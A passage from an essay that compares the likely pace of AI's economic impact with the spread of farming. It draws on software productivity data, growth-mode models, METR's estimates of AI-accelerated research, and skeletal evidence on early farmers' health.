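| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So a 180 per cent increase in commits became a 30 per cent increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the people in between, who still have to review the code and decide what to ship. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can stand in for the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made only to keep the example simple, a single stage then works like this:

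*Y*⁻³ = ½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³

Here *A* is the work arriving from the previous stage, *H* is the human effort available to process it, and *Y* is the output. All three equal 1 before AI. If AI raises *A* to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only to 1.24. Even if *A* were infinite, *Y* would reach only 1.26. Once the reviewers are busy, more code adds almost nothing to output, which can grow much further only if review becomes faster or unnecessary.

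The comparison is observational. Someone may adopt an AI tool because they are about to start a big project, and they would have written more code anyway. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI, and they also found no difference between the two groups before adoption. I trust the pattern across stages more than any single number in it, because a burst of enthusiasm should have raised releases too.

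Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work, because a new version counts once whether it contains one improvement or twenty. The data also omit most software that firms write for themselves, and in McKinsey's survey 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with AI. The true effect on useful software could well be larger than 30 per cent.

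However, faster programming had not yet led consumers to use more new software when Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a milder rise on Google Play, but the study found no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find good ones.

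### The argument that diffusion will be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that such gaps will last. They liken AI to electricity or the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They separate the invention of a method from innovation, which turns it into a product, and from diffusion, in which people and institutions adopt the product. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, but diffusion requires law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers. A better model directly speeds up only invention.

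Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, further divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. The figures for late 2026 fit this division well, with fast early adoption and little sign of adaptation. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in how much they collaborate. Their tasks have changed, but their organisations apparently work much as before.

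Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), after many readers had come to agree with it because GPT-5 disappointed them. They called this strange, since one product should not change anyone's view of the long-run course of AI. Their position is consistent, but it also means that the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute them, which makes the thesis hard to test. The most useful test is whether output rises soon after capability does. In software, output has risen less than a third as much as the amount of code might suggest.

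They expect the longest delays, again of decades, in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and institutions move slowly there. In early October 2026, 27.6 per cent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the 24.6 per cent of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. These figures don't show whether the expectation is right, because the Census figure combines uses that need no regulator's approval, such as drafting a clinic's letters, with uses that probably do, such as prescribing drugs. A legislature can grant legal permission in a day or withhold it indefinitely, and the Neolithic offers no guidance on how long it will take, because nothing in early farming corresponds to a licence.

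In his 2024 Roots of Progress essay *Big tech transitions are slow*, Jason Crawford draws on the history of machines. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steam took more than fifty years to become widely used in factories, and about a hundred in ships and locomotives. Two centuries after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, because people needed them to carry goods from the station to the door.

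Crawford gives two reasons for the delay. First, early engines were weak, heavy and wasteful, and inventors needed generations to improve them. Second, the system around the machine also had to change. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work.

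The first kind of delay is already shorter for AI. In 2024 Crawford wrote that AI had "scant ability to plan", but programmers now hand it entire tasks. The second kind is the one that matters for the forecast, and the gap between commits and releases looks like an early case of it. From these examples, and from farming, which "took thousands of years to spread", Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. Farming is the weakest part of this argument, because its spread across Europe was slowed by the time it took for the farming population to grow. That is a different kind of delay from the one at a factory whose owner has bought a motor but not yet rearranged the floor.

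In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) reaches a similar view but allows for faster change. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. Computers and communications technology had larger effects, and sooner. Kishtainy thinks AI's effects could arrive faster than those of earlier technologies if AI follows the example of computers and communications technology. He also notes that much of the economy consists of physical work, such as cutting hair or calming a toddler, which better software cannot do by itself.

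Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" is less cautious than it sounds. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind their timeline, argues that most people would have thought it quite fast before ChatGPT. It is extremely fast compared with the spread of farming, which advanced about 25 km in a generation, or roughly two to three decades.

### Whether AI agents remove the human step

Factory owners took decades to reorganise their factories around electric motors. People who expect AI to bring rapid change reply that an AI agent, a system that carries out a whole task by itself, might do the reorganising. Less reorganising might also be needed. If an agent could read the company's documents, ask questions and use the same programs as everyone else, it could fit into existing work with little help, much as a new employee does.

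Part of this reply has good support, because agents have spread fast. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, found that their use grew rapidly from March 2025, including in established organisations, and that contributions made with agents were larger than those by humans alone. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations that were scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent, which counts against the reply, because small firms without technical departments should have gained most from agents if agents needed little integration.

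The claim that agents remove the human step has much less support so far. Demirer and colleagues found that agents that work without supervision raised the cumulative increase in commits from about 140 to 180 per cent. Such agents can write a complete pull request, but in the workflows studied a person still had to review it before it became part of the product, so people had more to check. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the firms with the largest gains from AI redesign their work around it instead of adding it to existing routines. McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work, and successful firms may simply be better run, so this is suggestive at best. It still fits the history of the electric motor better than the idea that a firm can add an agent as it would a new colleague.

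The human step may not be permanent. A team could let one AI system review another's code, and the formula above implies a large jump in output once review is no longer scarce. Whether teams do this will depend on how often the reviewing system misses a serious error and who is liable when it does. Demirer and colleagues' data run only into 2026, and software is the field in which AI is most advanced. In most other occupations, nobody has yet measured how agents affect final output.

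### What carries over from farming

The growth of farming families set the speed at which farming spread across Europe, and AI has no useful counterpart to that limit. Computing power also has to grow before more copies of a model can run, but investors can expand it several times over within one human generation. Farming's pace of 1 km a year and the 3,000 years it took to cross Europe are therefore not evidence that AI will spread slowly.

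The difficulty of changing a whole way of life applies more closely to AI. Most use of AI in 2026 resembles pottery, which spread faster than farming because adults could take it up and otherwise live as before. An employee can learn to draft and search with AI in an afternoon, and the firm otherwise works as it did. Handing whole processes to AI is more like taking up farming, because the firm has to decide who checks the work, who is responsible for mistakes and what its staff now do.

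Established firms may never make that change. New companies built around AI could instead replace them, much as farmers replaced foragers in most of Europe. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, but this is far from showing that they are displacing older ones. Replacement would still be much faster than it was in the Neolithic, because a successful company can double in size in a year or two.

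Farmers in the Near East took a long time to develop a package of crops and animals that worked elsewhere. AI may likewise need reliable checking, suitable software and settled rules about liability before it can take over whole processes. This similarity suggests there will be some delay between a capable system and a changed economy, but we can't infer its length from the Neolithic case, because it depends on how fast people reorganise and how soon they trust AI to check its own work. The figures from 2026 are compatible with a delay of several years or several decades.

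## The argument that each great transition was faster than the last

Farming took more than 3,000 years to cross Europe, and Crawford treats this as a reason to expect a gradual transition to AI. But the same history can support a forecast of a rapid one. By one influential estimate, the world economy grew more than a hundred times faster after farming took hold than before, and industry brought another jump of similar size. If AI causes a third such jump, the economy could change beyond recognition within a few years.

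### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known version of this argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate. He describes each mode by its doubling time, the number of years the economy takes to double in size. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

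Hanson measures the economy by world product, the value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded it for most of history, so he adapted a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had inferred it from population estimates by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. For the deep past, Hanson used genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. Three growth modes closely fit the resulting 54 data points. He added an earlier mode for animals, whose largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

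| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumes that the next jump will be about as large as one of the earlier ones. In the industrial mode, the economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next mode speeds up growth by a factor of 246, as farming did, the economy will double every 1.3 weeks. The factor of 144 from the move to industry gives 2.3 weeks, and Hanson gets 2.1 weeks from the step from brain growth to foraging. In his illustration, such a mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

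When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, not every 6.3. He explains the difference by letting the modes overlap. If *F* is the output of the farming mode and *I* that of the industrial mode, total output *W* follows

*W*ᵃ = *F*ᵃ + *I*ᵃ

The larger *a* is, the more abruptly the faster mode takes over. The best fit is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, but only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson finds this plausible because farming and foraging competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming made each other more productive. He estimates that the industrial mode catches up with the older one only in 2020, so in 2000 the economy was still growing at less than half its eventual rate.

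His method is much less informative about when the next jump will come. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of world product as foraging or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings another way gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson tested the method on data up to 1900 alone, the industrial doubling time was almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry draws level moved to about 2060. That version also predicted that world product would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. He concludes that his estimates of speed are more reliable than his estimates of timing.

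### Slow by what measure

By Hanson's figures, the Neolithic transition was sudden compared with the foraging age before it, even though it took thousands of years. If the foraging economy doubled every 224,000 years, the 3,000 years that farming took to cross Europe were about 1.3 per cent of one doubling time. The 7,000 years between the first and last independent inventions of farming in Matranga's account were about 3 per cent.

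If a transition to AI took 1.3 per cent of a 15-year doubling time, it would last about ten weeks. But the industrial revolution took a much larger share, since the roughly 200 years from Newcomen's engine of 1712 to the early twentieth century were 22 per cent of a farming-era doubling time. At that share, a transition to AI would take a little over three years.

There is also no obvious reason why the length of a transition should depend on the doubling time before it. In the wave of advance model, the speed depends on the farmers and has little to do with the foragers' growth rate. So Hanson's doubling times are a good answer to anyone who takes "thousands of years" as proof that great transitions are gradual, but a poor basis for calculating how long the next one will last. For people who have to adjust, a human lifetime is a better measure than the doubling time. Farming took more than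 100 generations to cross Europe, while a three-year transition would take up a small part of one lifetime.

### Smooth acceleration

Other economists see growth as one continuous acceleration rather than a series of separate modes. Michael Kremer developed this view in a 1993 paper, starting from the idea that more people have more ideas. Once somebody has had a useful idea, everybody can use it, so a world with twice as many people should improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumed a Malthusian economy, in which population growth absorbs any gain in productivity until income per person returns to its old level.

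These two assumptions are enough to produce acceleration. Let *A* stand for technology and *P* for population. On a fixed amount of land, output is *A* × *P*ᵇ, where *b* is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is output divided by *P*, so it stays constant only if population grows at technology's growth rate divided by (1 − *b*). Technology's growth rate is proportional to *P*, so population's growth rate is too. A population twice as large therefore doubles in half the time.

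Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies a more general formula to world product, *y*:

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*ᴮ

If *B* is zero, growth is steady. Kremer's theory corresponds to a *B* of 1, and his population data gave an estimate of 1.22. Roodman added random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention, and let them affect later growth. He estimated *B* at 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE.

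With that value, each doubling of world product makes growth about 1.46 times as fast, so each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the one before. World product doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If the next doublings took 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on, the whole infinite series would take about 41 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's fitted model gives an earlier median date, 2047, because the long-run trend implies faster growth than the world has recently had.

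Output can't become infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and falling birth rates had slowed population growth below the curve's long before it. Roodman treats his own result only as a sign of direction. Output may still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI in his view, or the whole system may collapse if growth destroys something it needs, such as a natural resource.

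In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects a change within a century or so that takes less than five years and leaves the economy doubling every month or faster. Until then, growth could look ordinary. In Roodman's model, growth tends to speed up with every doubling, so there is no single break to wait for. Decades of steady or slowing growth therefore count more against smooth acceleration than against the general idea of modes.

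### The ancient population figures

Both theories depend on how many people were alive thousands of years ago, which nobody knows with any accuracy. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer and De Long both relied on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." A third well-known series, by Angus Maddison, drew heavily on the same atlas for the centuries before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

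A calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in an exchange with Garfinkel, shows that an error of perhaps 50 per cent in the population estimate for the year 1 could change whether growth appears to have sped up during the farming era. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But suppose the usual figure for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500. The same calculation then gives growth of about 100-fold, which is plausible, so growth need not have sped up.

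Garfinkel also fitted a formula like Roodman's to population data up to 1700. His estimate of *B* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with steady growth. He thinks a single change around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as a long acceleration, because energy, education, finance and organised research all changed within a few centuries. He adds that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to earlier growth, since farmers also cleared land, acquired more animals and spread crops to new places.

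Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, although any value above zero eventually leads to an explosion, and Garfinkel accepted the point. Garfinkel's range also stops just short of Roodman's 0.55, so his test does little to rule out acceleration. Christiano agrees that the ancient figures are too noisy to use, but argues that even without them, growth was very slow before farming and its acceleration after 1500 is well documented. Garfinkel answers that a one-off transition would also produce the acceleration after 1500. Karnofsky's best guess, in his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, is that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously. His assessment is fair for the whole of history, but the evidence from the farming era alone is too weak to favour either side.

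### Whether farming raised the growth rate

Archaeologists can estimate ancient population growth without the atlas, because larger populations leave more material for radiocarbon dating. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. They spread each date over the years it might represent, added up the results, and corrected for the greater loss of older material. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041 per cent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Earlier studies had found similar rates in Australia, and in Europe while people were farming or starting to farm.

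In Hanson's table, farming grew 246 times as fast as foraging, but Zahid and colleagues found that foragers and farmers grew at the same long-run rate. Even if Hanson is right that the farming economy doubled every 909 years, it grew less than twice as fast as the foragers in their study.

Growth must still have sped up at some point, because foragers can't have kept up that pace for two million years. Zahid and colleagues calculate that at 0.04 per cent a year, the billion people alive in 1800 would have descended from a few individuals about 50,000 years ago. The actual population then was larger, so earlier growth must have been slower on average. One explanation they suggest for the speed-up is the warm, stable climate after the ice age, which may also have led to farming. If the climate caused both, the first of Hanson's two economic jumps would be a poor precedent for AI, because a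 new technology would not have caused it.

Very different histories can also produce the same long-run average growth rate. European cemeteries and radiocarbon dates both show population growth rising after farming arrived. Farmers on empty land could double in about 22 years. If the land supported twenty times as many farmers as foragers, as LaPolice and colleagues assumed, filling it would take between four and five doublings, or about a century at that rate. Spread over 7,000 years, a twentyfold rise averages 0.04 per cent a year. A single burst of growth in Europe and steady growth in Wyoming could therefore produce the same average. Farming may have greatly increased the number of people the land could hold without permanently changing how fast that number grew.

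Christiano doubts that radiocarbon dates can track growth through a period when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. A farming village and a foraging camp with the same number of people may not leave the same amount of datable material. The finding is therefore tentative, but Hanson's estimate for foragers is no more certain, since it depends on a handful of guesses spread over two million years.

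### A pattern with two jumps

Even with perfect data, Hanson would have only two jumps to learn from, because his third compares the size of a brain with the size of an economy. His narrow range for the next doubling time, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, also depends on how he divides up history. In another version he simply added four modes together, splitting industry into two modes with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. The three-mode version fits only modestly better, with 8.5 per cent less squared error, but the four-mode version gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks (0.05 years) to four years. Doubling every four years would be extraordinary growth, though still slow enough for annual budgeting.

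Hanson's three-mode formula implies that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The slowdown is also a problem for the idea that growth accelerates smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind the long-run trend. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of his model, answers that history contains other slowdowns and that each ended in a burst of innovation. This is a good reason not to assume that the current slowdown is permanent, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since supporters can treat any slowdown as a pause.

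In his paper's abstract, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within the next century. Garfinkel, despite his criticism, does not find separate jumps reassuring. He says that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent. That seems reasonable, but the estimate has no time limit, so it includes a jump a thousand years from now.

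### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In Kremer's model, growth accelerated because more output supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop has weakened as families have had fewer children. AI could restore it if AI systems did research and the proceeds paid for more systems. AI companies are the natural place to look for the first signs, because their product might help build its successors.

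The most direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of it, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

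The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The estimate also concerns only test scores at one company. Doubling their rate of improvement is a far smaller change than a 144-fold jump in the growth of the world economy, though a change of this kind would have to come before such a jump.

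In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief of the rival lab Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of this work without making the whole process much faster, just as programmers with AI tools wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software. METR's estimate deserves more weight because its staff were outsiders who examined internal data, while Kavukcuoglu was describing his own company.

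*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential gains in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

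These results are somewhat at odds with the absence of obvious bottlenecks at Anthropic, though the team there also saw data on unreleased models. Deciding what to investigate next is closer to designing an evaluation than to writing code, and a program cannot quickly check whether the decision was right. While models remain weak at making such decisions, faster coding will give researchers more results to assess without giving them more time to do so. If models become good at making them, they could serve as the researchers in Kremer's loop, and the number of researchers would grow as fast as companies could build data centres.

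## Whether farming made people less healthy

Hanson and Roodman measured how fast the economy grew, not how well people lived. Extra food may support more people, or it may feed the same people better. The dominant view since the 1980s has been that farming supported more people but fed them less well. The evidence, which comes mostly from skeletons, supports this view for early farmers in parts of Europe, but much more weakly for farmers elsewhere.

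### How the claim arose

Researchers first assumed that populations boomed after farming began because farmers were healthier than foragers, according to Mummert, Esche and colleagues (2011), in *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition*. Cohen and Armelagos (1984), in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, argued that farmers were less healthy. Their contributors examined skeletons from before, during and after the change in 19 regions, with a focus on North America, and most found more infection and poorer nutrition among farmers. Many researchers were sceptical at first, according to Discover's *Early Farmers Were Sicker and Shorter Than Their Forager Ancestors*, but most of the later studies that Mummert and colleagues reviewed confirmed the decline. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* notes a few exceptions, in which height held steady or rose a little for a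 while.

Cohen and Armelagos warned that comparing foragers with farmers combines the effects of several changes, including denser population, new foods, farm work and permanent settlement, and that each needs its own test. Diamond omitted this warning from his popular 1987 essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. He blamed farming for hunger, epidemics, inequality and tyranny, and called its adoption "in many ways a catastrophe from which we have never recovered". He treated ill health and oppression together, but the evidence for each is separate, and farming could have caused either without the other.

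### What skeletons record

Height is the most common measure. Archaeologists estimate it from the length of the thigh bone, or the shin bone if the thigh bone is missing. Leg bones stop growing at the start of adulthood, so their length reflects conditions only in childhood and adolescence. A child who is short of food or fighting an infection has less energy for growth, but can often catch up if the hardship is brief. A short adult may therefore have had a long or severe period of hardship, or just short parents.

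Teeth record shorter episodes of illness or hunger. If either disturbs the cells that build a child's tooth enamel, it leaves a horizontal groove that stays visible in the adult. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations* cites research in the Nile basin, where the share of people with enamel defects rose from about 40 to 70 per cent when farming began. Later samples range from about 70 per cent in Upper Egypt (5000–3000 BC) to 40 per cent in Nubia (1720–1550 BC). The grooves are good evidence that something went wrong in childhood, but it is hard to tell what. *Cortical Bone Loss in Barcelona Across Time* lists malnutrition, infection, vitamin D deficiency, injury and inherited disorders among the possible causes. One researcher blamed the high Egyptian figures partly on heavy clothing that kept sunlight off children's skin.

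Tooth decay is a sign of a starchy diet, because bacteria in the mouth feed on starch and sugar, but this sign is also imperfect. *Life and death in Trypillia times* describes an elderly person who lived about 5,600 years ago in a farming settlement in Ukraine where people ate a lot of wheat. The person's four surviving teeth had no decay, perhaps because gritty food had worn down the surfaces where it usually starts.

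Archaeologists also look for clusters of tiny holes in the skull, in the roof of the eye socket or the vault that covers the brain. These lesions seem to form mainly before age ten. For decades researchers took them as a sign of anaemia, and because they became more common with farming, many concluded that anaemia was a farmers' disease.

### Height and genes

Most early farmers in Europe descended from migrants, so they may have differed in height from the local foragers for genetic reasons. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict height, and found that predicted height was high among European foragers and fell sharply when farming arrived. Comparing only the bones would therefore show a decline in height even if both groups had eaten equally well.

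Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied the bones and DNA of 167 people who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. For each person, they compared the height estimated from the bones with the height predicted from the genes. Food, disease and other living conditions might explain the difference.

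Relative to these predictions, Neolithic people were on average 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers who came before them. Later people gradually regained most of that height. On the same measure, they were taller than Neolithic people by an average of 2.0 cm in the Copper Age, 2.7 cm in the Bronze Age and 3.3 cm in the Iron Age.

If foragers and early farmers did not really differ, a gap as large as 3.8 cm would still turn up by chance about 4 times in 100. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap fell to 2.8 cm and the chance figure rose to 12 in 100, above the usual limit of 5. They had good reason to adjust, because predictions based on the genes of living people may be less accurate for ancient groups with a different ancestry. But the adjustment may also hide a real effect. Farming and early-farmer ancestry reached most of Europe together,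 so adjusting for ancestry also removes some of any effect of farming. A loss of about 3 cm is a reasonable estimate for early European farmers, though 167 people spread over 35,000 years are too few to establish it firmly.

### Different regions, different trends

Stock and colleagues have the largest sample, with 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. They arranged the skeletons by date instead of sorting them into foragers and farmers. The table compares the trend in height with when people in each region came to rely on farming.

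| Region | Farming well established (years ago) | Trend in height |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | 9,000 | Men's fell from 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then held steady until 3,000 years ago; women's was fairly stable |
| China | Gradual, over millennia | Stable, except for a fall among women after 3,000 years ago |
| Southern Europe | 7,500 | Fell from 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, then held steady |
| Central Europe | About 7,000 | Rose from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago |
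| Northern Europe | 4,000 in Scandinavia and the Baltic | Rose from 7,000 years ago, peaking 3,000 to 2,000 years ago |
| Nile Valley | 7,500 | No clear trend |
| South Asia | After 4,000 | Fell throughout the past 10,000 years |

In the Levant, southern Europe and South Asia, height began to fall before people depended on crops, so crops cannot have started the decline. But foragers in the Levant were already settling down while men there were becoming shorter. If settled life harmed growing children, the effects would have appeared before the first domesticated wheat. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against crops as the cause than against the whole change in how people lived.

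Stock and colleagues suggest that milk explains the increases in height in central and northern Europe. Most people lose the ability to digest milk sugar in early childhood, but a genetic variant that preserves it became common in these regions. Milk also contains a hormone that promotes growth. The dates fit only roughly. Much of the increase in height came before 5,000 years ago, but the evidence for strong selection on the variant is from after 3,000 years ago. Children may have grown taller on milk before the variant spread. The later part of the increase could instead be due to migration, since people from the Eurasian steppe brought genes for tallness.

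Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, report a worse outcome for central and south-east Europe. They measured 407 adults who lived between about 7100 BC and AD 850. Neolithic farmers were shorter and lighter than the foragers before them and the farmers after them. They also had shorter shins relative to their thighs, another sign of poor growth. Women were more affected than men. Body size then recovered gradually over about 6,000 years.

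The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Forager skeletons are scarce in central Europe, so Stock and colleagues, who found a rise there, were probably comparing early farmers mostly with later ones. Macintosh and colleagues included foragers, but all 52 came from Lepenski Vir and neighbouring Vlasac on the Danube. These people had plenty of fish and seem to have had fairly easy childhoods, so the comparison may exaggerate what a typical forager lost by taking up farming.

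The slow recovery in height is more informative, because when families today move from poor countries to rich ones, their children can become much taller within a single generation. If Neolithic farmers took thousands of years to regain their height, conditions for children probably improved very slowly. The improvement was also uneven. At Tápiószele, an Iron Age site in Hungary, men were taller than at a Bronze Age site in the same region, while women were shorter.

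In the central Mediterranean, people were getting shorter long before farming arrived about 8,100 years ago. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) estimates the height of 361 people from Italy and the surrounding islands, spanning 30,000 years. Average height drifted down for most of that time, fell faster from about 9,000 years ago, and reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. It then recovered, more slowly among women than among men. A smoothed curve through so few skeletons can't date a turning point to within a few centuries, so the steeper fall may have begun with farming or somewhat before it.

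Parkinson and colleagues also used 5,263 radiocarbon dates to track population size. The population began to grow when farming arrived and peaked about 7,500 years ago, so it grew while people's bodies shrank. The last three studies are not fully independent, because the anthropologist Jay Stock worked on all of them and they probably share some skeletons.

### Why more people could be less healthy

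Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, offer one explanation for both trends. Their premise is that the body divides a limited supply of energy among growth, reproduction, upkeep and defence against disease. In their account, farming increased that supply, but it also exposed people to more infection and allowed women to have children more often. Bodies then used more energy for defence and reproduction, leaving less for growth.

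A narrower diet could have made this worse. Farmers relied on a few crops that supplied plenty of calories but less protein and fewer vitamins and minerals, and one bad harvest could leave them hungry. This explanation is plausible but does not fit everywhere. The ratio of heavy to light nitrogen in human bone rises with the amount of meat and fish people eat, and in Parkinson and colleagues' data the average was only slightly lower in the Neolithic than among the last foragers. A collapse in animal protein is therefore unlikely to explain why Italy's farmers were short.

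Permanent villages brought people into closer contact with one another, their waste and their animals. They also seem to have shortened the gap between births. Suppose a forager has a child every four years for twenty years, and half of her children reach adulthood. She raises 2.5 on average. A farmer who has a child every two and a half years over the same period has eight, and if 40 per cent survive, she raises 3.2. In this invented example, the farming population grows faster although each child is less likely to survive, so extra food supports more people, as in a Malthusian economy.

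Farm work may have harmed people's health too. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less leisure. Children in farming societies also generally start work younger than forager children.

Wells and Stock's theory connects facts that otherwise look contradictory. But it is hard to test on prehistoric people, because bones show growth but little about how much energy someone used to fight infection or have children.

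### When animal diseases appeared

Ancient DNA can identify some infections directly. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched for microbes in the remains of 1,313 people from the past 37,000 years. Diseases that people catch from animals first appear in their data about 6,500 years ago and are most common about 5,000 years ago. Other infections are much older, as the earliest cases in the study show:

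| Disease | Earliest case (years ago) | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria | 11,300 | Forager in Russia |
| Hepatitis B | 9,800 | Forager in Siberia |
| Yersiniosis, a gut infection from meat | 6,400 | Forager in Denmark |
| Plague | 5,600 | Forager near Lake Baikal |
| Louse-borne relapsing fever | 5,600 | Farmer in Denmark |
| Malaria | 4,800–3,800 | Bronze Age person in central Europe |
| Leprosy | 1,400 | Iron Age person in Scandinavia |

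By 6,500 years ago, people in southern Europe had been farming for at least a thousand years, and those in the Levant for much longer. Height in the central Mediterranean had already reached its lowest point. If these dates are right, animal diseases came too late to have caused the first fall in height, though they may have worsened farmers' health afterwards.

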